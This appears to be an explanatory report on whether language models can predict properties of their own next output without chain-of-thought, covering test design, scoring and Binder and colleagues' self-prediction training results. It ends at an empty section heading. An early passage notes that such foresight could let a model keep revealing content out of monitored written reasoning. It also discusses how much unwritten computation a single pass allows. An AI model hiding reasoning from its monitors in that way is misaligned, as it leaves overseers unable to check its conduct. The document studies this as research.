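# Can language models predict their own next words without reasoning aloud?

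## What does it mean for a model to predict its own next words?

A large language model writes one small piece of text at a time, but researchers can ask it about text it hasn't written yet. For example, given the words "Near the summits of Mount", a model may continue with "Fuji". If it is given the same words in a fresh conversation and asked for only the second letter of what it would have written, the right answer is "u". That answer is a self-prediction, which is a claim about a property of the model's own output, made before the output appears in the text the model is reading. The example comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which trained several models to answer questions of this form.

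People care about this ability because a model that foresees a harmful continuation might steer away from it, or warn of it, before any of it appears. The ability could also weaken oversight. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with such foresight could keep revealing passages out of the written reasoning that people monitor.

### How a model produces text

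*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous words. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but a German sentence in the textbook has 12 words and 27 tokens. The software replaces each token with an index number and then with an embedding, which is a list of numbers, so the network never receives the letters of a word. If a model can spell, it has learned the spelling of its tokens from training and has to recall it when needed.

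The embeddings pass through the network's layers in order, and the last layer outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run through the network is called a forward pass, and the numbers the layers compute along the way are the model's activations. In a toy example with a four-word vocabulary, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08 after the text "So long and thanks for". The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special end marker.

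How the software picks depends on a setting, the temperature. The network's raw output is a score $u_i$ for each token $i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. In the toy example, as Jurafsky and Martin work it out, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 lifts "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At a temperature of 10 the four words are almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero the most probable token wins every time, and the same text always gets the same continuation. This matters for self-prediction. At temperature zero there is a single fact about what the model will write next, and an answer about it is right or wrong. At higher temperatures there are only odds, and a good self-prediction has to get the odds right.

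### Why writing things down adds computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. In a forward pass, each layer can use results from the layers below it, at the same position in the text and at earlier positions. Results from higher layers can reach lower layers only when the model outputs a token. The software appends that token to the text, and the next pass processes it starting from the first layer.

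Chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, uses this route. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer's depth limits how many computations it can do one after another without written steps, but writing $T$ steps can raise that number to $T$.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a model can complete between one readable token and the next. For a transformer with $L$ layers, activations of dimension $D$ and a text of $T$ tokens, the chain grows in proportion to at most $L(\log T + \log D)$. Ignoring the slow-growing logarithms, this is proportional to the number of layers, which is also how *An Operationalization of Opaque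 Serial Depth* (2026) summarises it for standard transformers. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the smallest version they examined and 11,662 for the largest. The true figures could be a good deal lower. Even so, a single pass is clearly long enough to leave room for some unwritten reasoning, though the model cannot make it longer for a harder question.

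### Four things that are easy to confuse

Producing the next token is what a language model ordinarily does. When it writes "Fuji", a reader can see that the second letter is "u", but the model may not have used that letter at all. Skill at predicting the next token also carries over to other tasks less than one might expect. Binder and colleagues note that models with only pretraining give well-calibrated probabilities for next tokens, meaning that tokens given a 70% chance turn up about 70% of the time. But such a model can't necessarily judge, before answering a question, whether it knows the answer.

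Self-prediction requires the model to write "u", the second letter of "Fuji", when "Fuji" appears nowhere in the text. Once the question about the second letter is part of the text, the model's actual next word is its answer to that question, and "Fuji" is only the word it would have written without the question. The model therefore has to work out something about one continuation while producing another.

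A researcher can also look for the letter without asking the model, usually with a probe. Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) describe the method as training classifiers on a network's internal representations and evaluating their accuracy. A probe might predict "u" from the activations after "Near the summits of Mount". That would show that a classifier can extract the information, but not whether the model can use it when asked.

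Finally, a model can judge text that already exists. If "Fuji" is already in the conversation and the model reports its second letter, it is reading, or at least recalling the spelling of a token in front of it. Sentiment classification is another example. To classify the sentence "I like Jackie Chan", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, we ask the model for its sentiment and check whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next token. Anyone could have written the sentence, and the task does not concern the model's own future output.

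### A definition

Naphade and colleagues, a group at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the task a general form in March 2026. Fix a horizon $K$, the number of future tokens that matter, and a property $g$ that one can check once those tokens exist. In slightly simplified notation, the quantity the model has to predict is

$$f_K(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x_1,\ldots,x_K \sim \pi}\big[g(s;\, x_1,\ldots,x_K)\big].$$

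Here $s$ is the text so far, and $\pi$ is the model's policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token given the text. The next $K$ tokens are $x_1,\ldots,x_K$. The notation under the $\mathbb{E}$ means that the model draws these tokens from $\pi$ one at a time, adding each one to the text before drawing the next. The function $g$ takes the text and the continuation and returns a number. The expected value, $\mathbb{E}$, is the average of $g$ over every possible continuation, weighted by probability.

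A model meets the definition if it can "directly compute" this quantity with high accuracy, where "directly" means without written reasoning. How high the accuracy must be depends on how each test is scored. Naphade and colleagues call a model that succeeds "introspective", which is a broad use of the word. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies predictions of this kind as self-modelling and reserves "introspection" for something more demanding.

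A letter property makes the smallest example. Suppose that a model, asked to name an animal, says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the distribution that Binder and colleagues use as an illustration. Let each animal be a single token, so that $K = 1$, and let $g$ equal 1 if the second letter is "a" and 0 otherwise. Then

$$f = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.7.$$

Suppose the second letter of a model's next word is "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30% of the time. Asked for that letter, a model that predicts itself perfectly would answer "a" with probability 0.7 and "e" with probability 0.3. But the most probable second letter may not be in the most probable word. For example, a model might write "dog" 40% of the time and "cat" and "bat" 30% each at temperature 1. The most common second letter would then be "a", at 60%. At temperature zero, the model would write "dog",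 so the correct answer would be "o". A test therefore has to specify the temperature, because the correct answer can depend on it.

(Naphade and colleagues credit the first demonstration of next-token spelling to a 2024 paper by Kadavath and others. Their reference list gives only a placeholder where its identifier should be, and the result they describe matches the work of Binder and colleagues.)

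For toxicity the horizon has to be longer, since one token rarely settles whether a remark is offensive. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, offer a ready-made choice of $K$ and $g$. They let models continue a prompt for up to 20 tokens, 25 times over, and scored each continuation with Perspective API, an automated tool that returns a number between 0 and 1. They read the number as the probability that the text is toxic, which the tool's makers define as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. (The tool will have to be replaced in future work: according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it shuts down at the end of 2026.)

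Suppose 22 of the 25 continuations score 0.04 and three score 0.8. The average is about 0.13, which is the estimate of $f$ a model would have to match. If $g$ instead returns 1 for scores of at least 0.5 and 0 for lower scores, the expected value becomes the chance of a toxic continuation, here 3 in 25, or 0.12. Gehman and colleagues reported the worst score among the 25, which would be 0.8 here. An expected value describes the typical continuation, so it can look reassuring even when a small share of the continuations is very bad.

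The two examples also differ in how much computation they require. With $K = 1$, the ordinary forward pass already produces the whole distribution over next tokens, so the model only has to combine it with knowledge of spelling. With $K = 20$ and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible continuations, and generating just one takes 20 passes in sequence. A model that answers in a single pass cannot generate its continuation token by token first, so it must use some shortcut. This might be a rough plan of what it is about to write, or just a sense of how texts like the prompt usually continue.

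### Why the tests forbid written reasoning

A model that can use a chain-of-thought doesn't need to predict its next words, because it can write them out and inspect them. Asked for the second letter of its next word, it could write "I would say Fuji" and then answer "u". To predict the toxicity of its output, it could draft 20 tokens and judge the draft. In both cases the model would be judging existing text, so a correct answer would not show what it could have predicted before writing that text. Naphade and colleagues therefore instruct models to answer immediately, without thinking step by step. Binder and colleagues also prohibit chain-of-thought, hypothesizing that basic introspective abilities do not depend on written reasoning.

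Asking for a property of the output also rules out a shortcut. If the question were just "what would your output be?", a model could ignore it and continue the prompt as usual. Identifying a property of that output takes at least one further step.

The ban applies only to writing, so a model can still do whatever it is able to inside the pass. Naphade and colleagues use "self-simulation" to mean the drafting that their rule excludes. Binder and colleagues use it for an unwritten process in which the model internally computes its likely answer and then reads a property off it. This report uses the second meaning from here on. In that sense, self-simulation is a possible explanation for success on these tests and doesn't break their rules.

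### Short horizons, long horizons and the comparison with movement

Naphade and colleagues distinguish short-horizon prediction from long-horizon prediction, which concerns properties that emerge only over an extended stretch of text, such as manipulation and persona drift (a gradual change in the character a model presents). Formally they let $K$ go to infinity, but in practice they use a large finite value. One of their long-horizon tests gives a model an ethical dilemma and has it predict, without reasoning, which option it would favour after reasoning at length. This differs from naming a letter because the reasoning might change the verdict, and the model has to anticipate that change without going through the steps that would produce it.

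They compare the short-horizon kind to motor control. *Forward models for physiological motor control* (Miall and Wolpert, 1996) describes the idea that the central nervous system contains a forward model of the body, which predicts the body's next state from its current state and a motor command. *Self-, other-, and joint monitoring using forward models* (Pickering and Garrod, 2014) gives the example of a reaching hand. Someone decides to move a hand and predicts that in 300 milliseconds it will be 500 millimetres from the body and 30 degrees left of the midline. The prediction is ready well before the movement ends. If the hand arrives at 31 degrees, the one-degree error is used to correct the next command.

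Pickering and Garrod extend the account to speech. They hold that a speaker predicts features of an utterance before saying it, such as whether the next word will be a noun, refer to something edible, or begin with a vowel. These features are properties in the sense of $g$, and predicting the last one is close to the letter test.

The mechanisms are less similar. In the account of speech, a copy of the command goes to a separate predictor while the main system prepares the utterance, and the speaker then checks the prediction against the result. A language model has no known separate predictor, and the same network produces both the continuation and the prediction of it. The model also can't check its prediction, because the researcher generates the real continuation in a separate conversation and doesn't show it to the model that made the prediction.

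## How is such a test built and scored?

The test uses two separate conversations with the same model. In one, the researcher gives the model a prompt, such as "Complete the next number: 1, 4, 6", and records its response, called the object-level output. In the other, which starts empty, the researcher puts the same prompt inside a hypothetical question that asks whether the model's response would be an even or an odd number. A short program then checks whether the recorded output is even or odd and compares the result with the model's prediction. In an example from Binder and colleagues, the model writes 2 and predicts "even", so its prediction is correct.

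One study used twelve sets of prompts, including unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, lists of animals and multiple-choice questions. Models had to predict properties of their own output, such as the letter or word at a given position, whether it starts with a vowel, and whether the chosen option favours wealth. Naphade and colleagues used creative-writing prompts and had models predict a word at a given position. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the recorded word exactly, apart from capitals and punctuation.

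Some properties, such as whether a response is a refusal, are harder for a program to check. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tests whether models foresee their own refusals, using three sessions per request. In the first, the model predicts whether it will provide an answer. In the second, it receives the request and responds. In the third, it reads its response and judges whether that response contains an answer. This judgment determines whether the prediction was correct, though an outside reader might classify the response differently.

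### Keeping the prediction out of the conversation

The conversations have to be separate because a model can make its own prediction come true. Suppose a model would normally say "cat" when asked to name an animal. If it first has to predict the second letter of its answer in the same conversation, it might guess "i" at random. It is then likely to name an animal such as "lion", because language models tend to continue a text in a way that fits it. A model that did this every time would score 100% without foreseeing anything. Reversing the order doesn't help, because the model could then read the letter off the animal it had named.

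This is easier to avoid with language models than with people. Binder and colleagues mention an experiment by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), who asked participants how they would act in a moral dilemma and then put them in a real-life version one to two weeks later. The participants could still remember what they had said, whereas a model tested in two separate conversations has no record of one during the other.

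Training can bring back a milder form of the problem. Training models to predict themselves also slightly changed what they wrote, so Binder and colleagues had to compare the predictions with the trained models' outputs. The training might also have made the outputs easier to predict, for instance by making a few answers more common. The researchers checked this by resampling the prompts so that the outputs before and after training were about equally varied, and the results held.

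If a model predicts that it will write something harmful, such as an insult, and then avoids writing it, the prediction turns out false even though it was useful as a warning. Researchers can only measure accuracy reliably when the model cannot act on its prediction.

### When a property question is too easy

A property question is meant to stop a model from simply answering the prompt, but it doesn't when the property is the first word. A model that ignores the hypothetical wording and starts answering will write the right word, so the test is nearly the same as ordinary text generation. To give the third word, the model has to skip two words that it hasn't written. In tests by Binder and colleagues, a trained version of Meta's Llama 70B predicted its first word correctly 67% of the time and its third word 6% of the time.

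Naphade and colleagues ask for words instead of tokens partly to avoid trivial continuations, but a common first word is often a single token anyway. They also report one score for all word positions together. Their main text gives the positions as 1 to 10 and their appendix as 1 to 3. If all positions count equally, a model that only ever got the first word right would score 10% in one case and 33% in the other. It would be better to report the first word separately. (The sample answer in their prompt is "The", which is a common way to start an English sentence, so copying it would sometimes earn a point.)

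A question can also be too easy because every model would write the same thing. If a model is asked to predict the second digit of its answer to 9 × 4, a correct "6" shows only that it can multiply. Binder and colleagues therefore chose prompts that different models tend to answer differently.

### The answer key depends on the scoring rule

Recall the model that names "dog" 40% of the time and "cat" and "bat" 30% each, so that the correct second letter is "o" at temperature zero but most often "a" at temperature 1. Here is how three ways of answering would score:

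| Predicted second letter | Accuracy against the temperature-zero output | Expected accuracy against an output sampled at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "o" | 100% | 40% |
| Always "a" | 0% | 60% |
| "a" 60% of the time, "o" 40% | 40% | 52% |

With sampled outputs, no strategy can beat 60% on this prompt, because the output varies. The ceiling for a whole test is the probability of the most likely property value, averaged over the prompts. If half the prompts were like this one and the rest each always produced the same letter, the ceiling would be 80%, and a score of 72% would be only 8 points below it.

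The answers of the model in the bottom row match its own odds perfectly, but they agree with a sampled output only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, less often than if the model always answered "a". Accuracy is highest when a model always names the likeliest value, so it is a poor score for a model that expresses its uncertainty by varying its answers.

Scoring at temperature zero has a different drawback. A model that added up the probabilities of all its possible next words would answer "a", which counts as wrong. To answer "o", the model has to pick its most likely word and then spell it. Binder et al. and Naphade et al. both use temperature zero for their main letter and word tests, so a model that adds up probabilities would lose points on prompts like this one.

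If the researcher wants an expected value instead, the correct answer is neither letter but the number 0.6, the probability of an "a".

### Estimating how often an output is toxic

Suppose again that 3 out of 25 sampled continuations are toxic, an estimate of 0.12. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{25}} \approx 0.065.$$

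The standard error is more than half the size of the estimate. A standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 30%, so the researcher couldn't tell from this prompt alone whether a forecast of 6% or 20% was better. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take over 1,000 continuations. Testing many prompts and averaging the results usually makes more sense.

The forecast must also be about the same event as the answer key. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) describes the usual measure of toxicity probability, which counts whether at least one of 25 continuations scores above 0.5. If each continuation has a 12% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.88^{25}$, or about 96%. A model that correctly forecasts 12% for a single continuation would therefore be very wrong if scored against the set of 25.

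Sampling settings can also affect the score. *Whispering Experts* (2024) drew continuations at temperature 1 but only from the 50 most probable tokens at each step, so the toxicity rate it measured may differ from the rate under unrestricted sampling.

The score also depends on the judge. *Whispering Experts* replaced Perspective API with its own classifier because the company behind the API can change the underlying model without notice. A change between two runs could alter the tested model's accuracy even if its predictions and outputs stayed the same. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that Perspective API may flag African American Vernacular English as toxic, can miss implicit toxicity, and puts every kind of toxicity on a single scale. A model that correctly predicted a veiled insult could therefore lose a point because the judge missed it.

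### Scoring a probability forecast

Researchers can get a probability from a model in two ways. Naphade and colleagues have it write a probability for each option in an ethical dilemma. Binder and colleagues ask it the same hypothetical question 20 times at temperature 1 and count how often it gives each answer. The two methods can disagree, since a model may answer "a" in 14 of 20 runs and still write "50%" when asked for the probability of "a".

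A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is $p$, the average score is

$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term remains even when the forecast is perfect. For a prompt with a 12% chance of toxicity, a perfect forecast averages 0.1056, a forecast of 20% averages 0.112, and a forecast of 0% averages 0.12. These scores are close together, so a test of rare events needs a lot of data to distinguish a good forecaster from one that always predicts 0%.

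Naphade and colleagues compare whole distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the actual probability of option $i$ and $q_i$ is the forecast. The divergence is zero for a perfect match and grows quickly when a forecast nearly rules out something that does happen. With a true toxicity rate of 12%, a forecast of 20% gives 0.023, while a forecast of 1% gives 0.195. The forecasts miss by similar amounts, 8 and 11 percentage points, but the second has a divergence more than eight times as large.

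For the ethical dilemmas, the actual distribution is the average over ten runs in which the model reasons at length. Naphade and colleagues compare this distribution with the model's prediction and, as a baseline, with its immediate answer to the dilemma. If the prediction is no closer to the actual distribution than the immediate answer is, the model might just be reporting its first opinion.

Calibration, the match between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies, is useful but not sufficient. If 12% of all continuations in a test are toxic, a model that forecasts 12% for every prompt is perfectly calibrated, even though its forecasts don't distinguish dangerous prompts from harmless ones.

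To measure calibration, Binder and colleagues sample 20 outputs and 20 predictions for each of 1,000 prompts. They count outputs that share a property together, so "cat" and "bat" both count towards "a", and sort the resulting frequencies into bins. In each bin, they compare the average actual frequency with the average predicted frequency. If the letters in a bin came up 70% of the time on average and the model predicted them 50% of the time, that bin has an error of 20 points. The mean absolute deviation is the average error over all bins.

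Unlike the usual definition, this one bins by actual frequency, so a model that gave the same forecast for every prompt would do badly in the high and low bins. But errors within a bin can cancel. If two letters each come up half the time and the model predicts them 20% and 80% of the time, the average is 50% and the measured error is zero. Sampling noise can instead inflate the measured error. A letter that came up in all 20 outputs may have a true probability of 95%, so even a perfect predictor's forecast would look slightly too low.

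### Ruling out simpler explanations

A model could score well just by knowing its general habits. If it writes even numbers 80% of the time, it can be 80% accurate by always predicting "even". Binder and colleagues therefore compute a most-common-answer baseline separately for each model, task and property, and count any result that doesn't beat it as a failure. Comparing results with random guessing is not enough, as one part of Ezra and colleagues' benchmark shows. Models listed five words they associate with a target word and, in a separate session, predicted which words from a set of options were on the list. The best model reached 63%, which Ezra and colleagues compare with 50% for guessing. But most of the options were not on the lists, so always answering "no" would also have scored above 50%.

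The prompt alone may also reveal the answer. An insulting prompt, for example, tends to draw an insulting continuation, which any reader could guess. Researchers can test for this by training a classifier to predict the answer from the input alone. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, applied this control to a related kind of experiment, in which researchers compute labels from a model's activations and have the model predict the labels for new sentences. A simple classifier matched or outperformed the model using only the sentences' embeddings before any layer had processed them. Singh and colleagues also shuffled the labels used to train the probe that defined the task, which broke the link between the labels and the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label.

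The equivalent for self-prediction would be a classifier trained on prompts and the properties of the model's recorded outputs. If the classifier matched the model's accuracy, the model would not need any information about itself to do the task. Lower accuracy would be weaker evidence that the model does need such information, because a better classifier might still match it.

Cross-prediction uses a second language model as the outside observer. Binder and colleagues trained both models on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested them on new prompts. They also swapped the roles. If each model predicts itself better than the other can, the advantage can't come from one being more capable overall. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained to predict Llama 70B, its accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so more examples didn't close the gap. Naphade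 and colleagues make the comparison without any training, which avoids teaching models a special skill but gives the outside model much less information about the model it is predicting. Song and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, object that even a well-trained observer may be at a disadvantage simply because models predict similar models better and each model is most similar to itself.

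The wording of the question could favour the model that predicts itself, because in cross-prediction the second model is asked what "you" would write although the right answers come from a different model. Binder and colleagues replaced "you" with "another model" in one comparison, and accuracy rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%. A researcher can also paraphrase the hypothetical question and check that the answers stay the same, in case the model has only learned to associate a particular phrase with particular letters. The paraphrase must leave the inner prompt untouched. Rewording "Near the summits of Mount" could change what the model writes, and the researcher would have to record the output again.

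Some models refuse to predict and may reply that a language model can't know what it would have said. Binder and colleagues found that models without special training refuse about half of the hypothetical questions, and they counted these refusals as wrong. Leaving refusals out would let a model raise its score by declining the hard questions, but counting them as wrong makes the score depend on willingness to answer as well as ability. A model that refuses half the questions and gets 60% of the rest right scores 30%, and training it merely to answer could double that score without improving its ability to predict its own answers. Reporting the refusal rate next to the accuracy therefore helps. If the model refuses the original prompt, there is usually no second letter or third word to predict, so Binder and colleagues drop the prompt from the test.

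Finally, the researcher has to confirm that the model didn't reason in writing before it answered, since many current models write a long draft that the user never sees. Naphade and colleagues forbid reasoning only in the prompt, which doesn't reliably turn off the reasoning mode that some of their models have, such as xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Ezra and colleagues include reasoning models on purpose, so a correct prediction on their benchmark may come from a draft that the model wrote and then read. A stricter test would disable reasoning in the software settings and check how many tokens, including hidden ones, the model generated before its answer, ideally none. Naphade and colleagues require the answer to open with a bracket and the label "word", and even these few tokens give the model extra forward passes before it gives its prediction.

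## Can a model be trained to predict the spelling of its next output?

A model can be trained to correctly predict an early letter of its own answer about half the time, even for kinds of prompts it didn't train on. Binder and colleagues reported this in October 2024 and published a revised version in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They tested three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Newer models have superseded all four, so the scores apply only to the models of 2024. The experiments still matter because later work either repeats them or argues about what they mean.

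### What the models trained on

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on new examples. Here, each example paired a hypothetical question with its correct answer. For instance, if a model answered "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo", the example contained the question about the second letter and the answer "o". The example didn't include the word "Togo", so the model had to learn to produce the letter from the prompt and question alone.

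Each model went once through about 30,000 such examples, which came from six sets of prompts. Another six sets appeared only in the test:

| Used for training | Used only for testing |
|---|---|
| Unfinished sentences from Wikipedia | Unfinished sentences from stories |
| Lists of countries | Lists of animals |
| Lists of colours | Lists of English words |
| Dilemmas about gaining wealth | Dilemmas about short-term rewards |
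| Dilemmas about gaining power | Dilemmas about self-preservation |
| Multiple-choice science questions (ARC) | Multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU) |

The questions covered ten properties. Six of them were the first, second and third character of the answer and its first, second and third word. The other four were yes-or-no or two-way questions: whether the answer starts with a vowel, whether a number is even or odd, whether the chosen option is among a given set (for example, "A or C"), and whether it fits a described ethical stance, such as seeking wealth. (The even-or-odd question needs lists of numbers. The paper shows an example of such a list but includes them in neither group of six.)

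Binder and colleagues point out in their 2024 preprint that training and testing used the same properties. A model that had practised on the second letters of countries was tested on the second letters of animals. Success therefore shows that the skill carries over to new prompts, but not that it carries over to new kinds of question.

### How much the training helped

After training, average accuracy on the new prompt sets rose from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 70B and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5. Before training, the models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer.

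These averages mix two-way questions, where guessing gets half right, with questions that have dozens or thousands of possible answers. It is more useful to look at the properties separately. Here are the scores that Binder and colleagues give for seven of them, before and after training:

| Property | GPT-4o | Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second character | 19.0% → 49.8% | 19.1% → 47.6% | 16.0% → 32.3% |
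| First word | 41.5% → 63.2% | 28.4% → 67.3% | 3.5% → 45.6% |
| Third word | 7.4% → 8.8% | 1.6% → 6.2% | 3.0% → 3.1% |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3% → 74.4% | 51.2% → 64.0% | 42.0% → 73.9% |
| Even or odd | 40.4% → 60.7% | 57.7% → 63.2% | 60.4% → 45.9% |
| Ethical stance | 78.0% → 86.8% | 60.4% → 72.7% | 38.7% → 62.1% |
| Among given options | 77.5% → 92.3% | 84.6% → 89.3% | 71.1% → 86.6% |

(The overall averages are lower than these rows suggest, presumably because they include harder properties that the table leaves out, such as the second word.)

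The best evidence on spelling comes from asking models to predict the second character of their output. After training, the accuracy of both GPT-4o and Llama 70B rose from about one in five to about one in two. But GPT-3.5 got worse at predicting whether its number would be even or odd, and ended up less accurate than chance.

Some of the improvement probably comes from the models refusing less often, since the untrained models refused many questions and refusals counted as errors. GPT-3.5's score of 3.5% on the first word is hard to explain otherwise, because a model can get the first word right by ignoring the hypothetical and answering the prompt. After training, the models answered nearly every question. The rise from 32.6% to 49.4% is therefore not a clean measure of how much better GPT-4o became at predicting its answers.

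The trained models mostly learned to spell the start of an answer, and very little about what comes after the first word. GPT-4o predicted its first character correctly 58.4% of the time, its second 49.3% and its third 38.7%. Its accuracy fell much more steeply for words, from 61.6% for the first to 15.1% for the second and 8.6% for the third. Llama 70B had the same pattern, with 63.7%, 47.7% and 30.0% for characters and 67.3%, 12.2% and 6.1% for words. The third character usually belongs to the first word, so a model that has worked out that word only needs to know how to spell it. To predict the second word, the model has to work out the first without writing it, then work out another that depends on it.

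Even the spelling step seems to lose some information. A model that can predict its first word should also be able to give that word's first letter, and a wrong guess at the word will sometimes share the letter. If both scores cover the same prompts, the first-character score should therefore be at least as high as the first-word score. It was three to four points lower for GPT-4o, Llama 70B and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was the exception, scoring 62.1% on the character and 41.6% on the word.

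### Could another model learn the same thing?

Binder and colleagues ran the cross-prediction test on several pairs of models to find out whether the 30,000 examples alone explain the improvement. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. After training on Llama's behaviour, GPT-4o predicted it correctly only 31.8% of the time, although GPT-4o is the more capable model overall. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama 70B predicted GPT-4o's behaviour with 36.6% accuracy.

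GPT-4 also predicted itself about 13 points better than GPT-4o predicted it. GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points, and it had none on the prompt sets used for training. Binder and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was too weak to work out both an answer and a property of that answer in one step.

The comparison avoids the problem with refusals, because training had led both models in each pair to answer. It also gives the outside model a small advantage, because that model's training examples came from the trained version of the other model, the same version it had to predict.

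GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama 70B rose from 30.8% after 1,000 examples to 35.2% after 10,000, where it levelled off. Binder and colleagues don't explain why this is higher than the 31.8% in their main comparison, but even 35.2% is 13 points below Llama 70B's accuracy at predicting itself. When GPT-4o predicted GPT-4, its accuracy levelled off at 36.2%.

The results also make it unlikely that the models follow a simple rule, such as repeating the last item in a list, because a capable outside model would have learned it from the examples. Researchers disagree about whether the remaining advantage amounts to introspection. Singh and colleagues, for instance, stress that it comes from fine-tuning and is consistent with self-simulation.

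### Odds that the training never mentioned

The training examples contained only the answers that a model gives at temperature zero. If a model would name a cat 60% of the time and a dog 40%, the example included only "a", the second letter of "cat", and left out the 40% chance of "o". A model that had learned these examples perfectly would answer "a" every time, even when sampled at temperature 1, so its predictions would be accurate but would not reflect the odds.

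The trained models' predictions partly reflected how often the models gave each answer. Before training, Llama 70B's predicted frequencies for the second letters of its animal names were off by an average of 23.0 percentage points. Self-prediction training reduced the error to 8.7 points, while GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama, was off by 21.3 points. The training data didn't contain these frequencies, so Llama's predictions must have drawn on something else that varies with its own odds of giving each answer. Binder and colleagues take this as a sign that the model works with a whole distribution of possible answers, not just the most likely one.

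The result is weaker for other properties. These are the average differences in percentage points, where lower is better:

| Model and property | Before training | Model predicting itself | Outside model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first word | 20.6 | 6.2 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o, second character | 18.3 | 12.5 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o, ethical stance | 45.6 | 6.9 | 42.4 |
| GPT-4o, among options | 26.4 | 11.9 | 18.0 |
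| Llama 70B, first word | 23.4 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
| Llama 70B, second character | 23.0 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama 70B, ethical stance | 24.8 | 25.3 | 19.5 |
| Llama 70B, among options | 14.0 | 12.9 | 17.0 |

GPT-4o improved on all four properties. Llama 70B improved a lot on words and letters but hardly at all on the multiple-choice questions. On ethical stance, the outside model's predictions matched Llama's odds better than Llama's own predictions did.

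The paper also reports that predictions were well calibrated for the second and third most likely letters, with differences of 3.4 to 4.5 points. For the most likely letter, the difference was 12.3 points for Llama 70B and 22.1 for GPT-4o. This contrast is partly arithmetic, because if a letter comes up only 5% of the time, a model that never predicts it is off by just 5 points. GPT-4o did poorly on the most likely letter, which is the harder test.

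### What happens when the model's behaviour changes

A model might also succeed by memorising facts about itself during training, but those facts would go out of date if its behaviour changed. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 responses from a different model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples were ordinary prompts and answers, with no hypothetical questions. The aim was to shift GPT-4o's answers in some sensible direction, including on prompts outside the 1,000, rather than to turn it into a copy of Claude.

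The researchers then picked new prompts on which GPT-4o's answers had changed, and asked it the hypothetical questions again. For example, if it used to continue a list of countries with "Somalia" and now continued it with "China", predicting "o" as the second letter would match its old behaviour, and predicting "h" would match its new behaviour. On average, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

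For the second character, the scores were 33.8% for the new behaviour and 23.7% for the old; for the third, they were 24.9% and 18.3%. The difference was largest for ethical stance, at 76.0% and 24.0%. That property has only two possible answers, so on a prompt where the answer changed, every prediction that misses the new answer matches the old one. The 76.0% should therefore be compared with the 50% that guessing would give.

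GPT-4's predictions followed its new behaviour even more clearly, with 33.6% against 12.2%. Llama 70B averaged 30.4% against 19.5%, but it still described its old behaviour when the question was about its third character or whether its choice was among given options. (The scores that the conference version prints for GPT-3.5 seem to be a mistake. They are identical to its scores before and after self-prediction training, and on one yes-or-no property the matches with old and new behaviour add up to 158%.)

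Binder and colleagues adjusted the test prompts to rule out the possibility that GPT-4o's answers had merely become easier to guess, and the model's result was almost unchanged, at 36.3% and 21.3%.

This is good evidence against the idea that the models rely on a stored list of habits. We would expect this result if the prediction and the answer depend on many of the same parts of the network, so that changing one also changes the other. But when the researchers used more than 1,000 examples, the models began to lose the ability to predict themselves, although early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would preserve more of that ability.

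### Where the training failed

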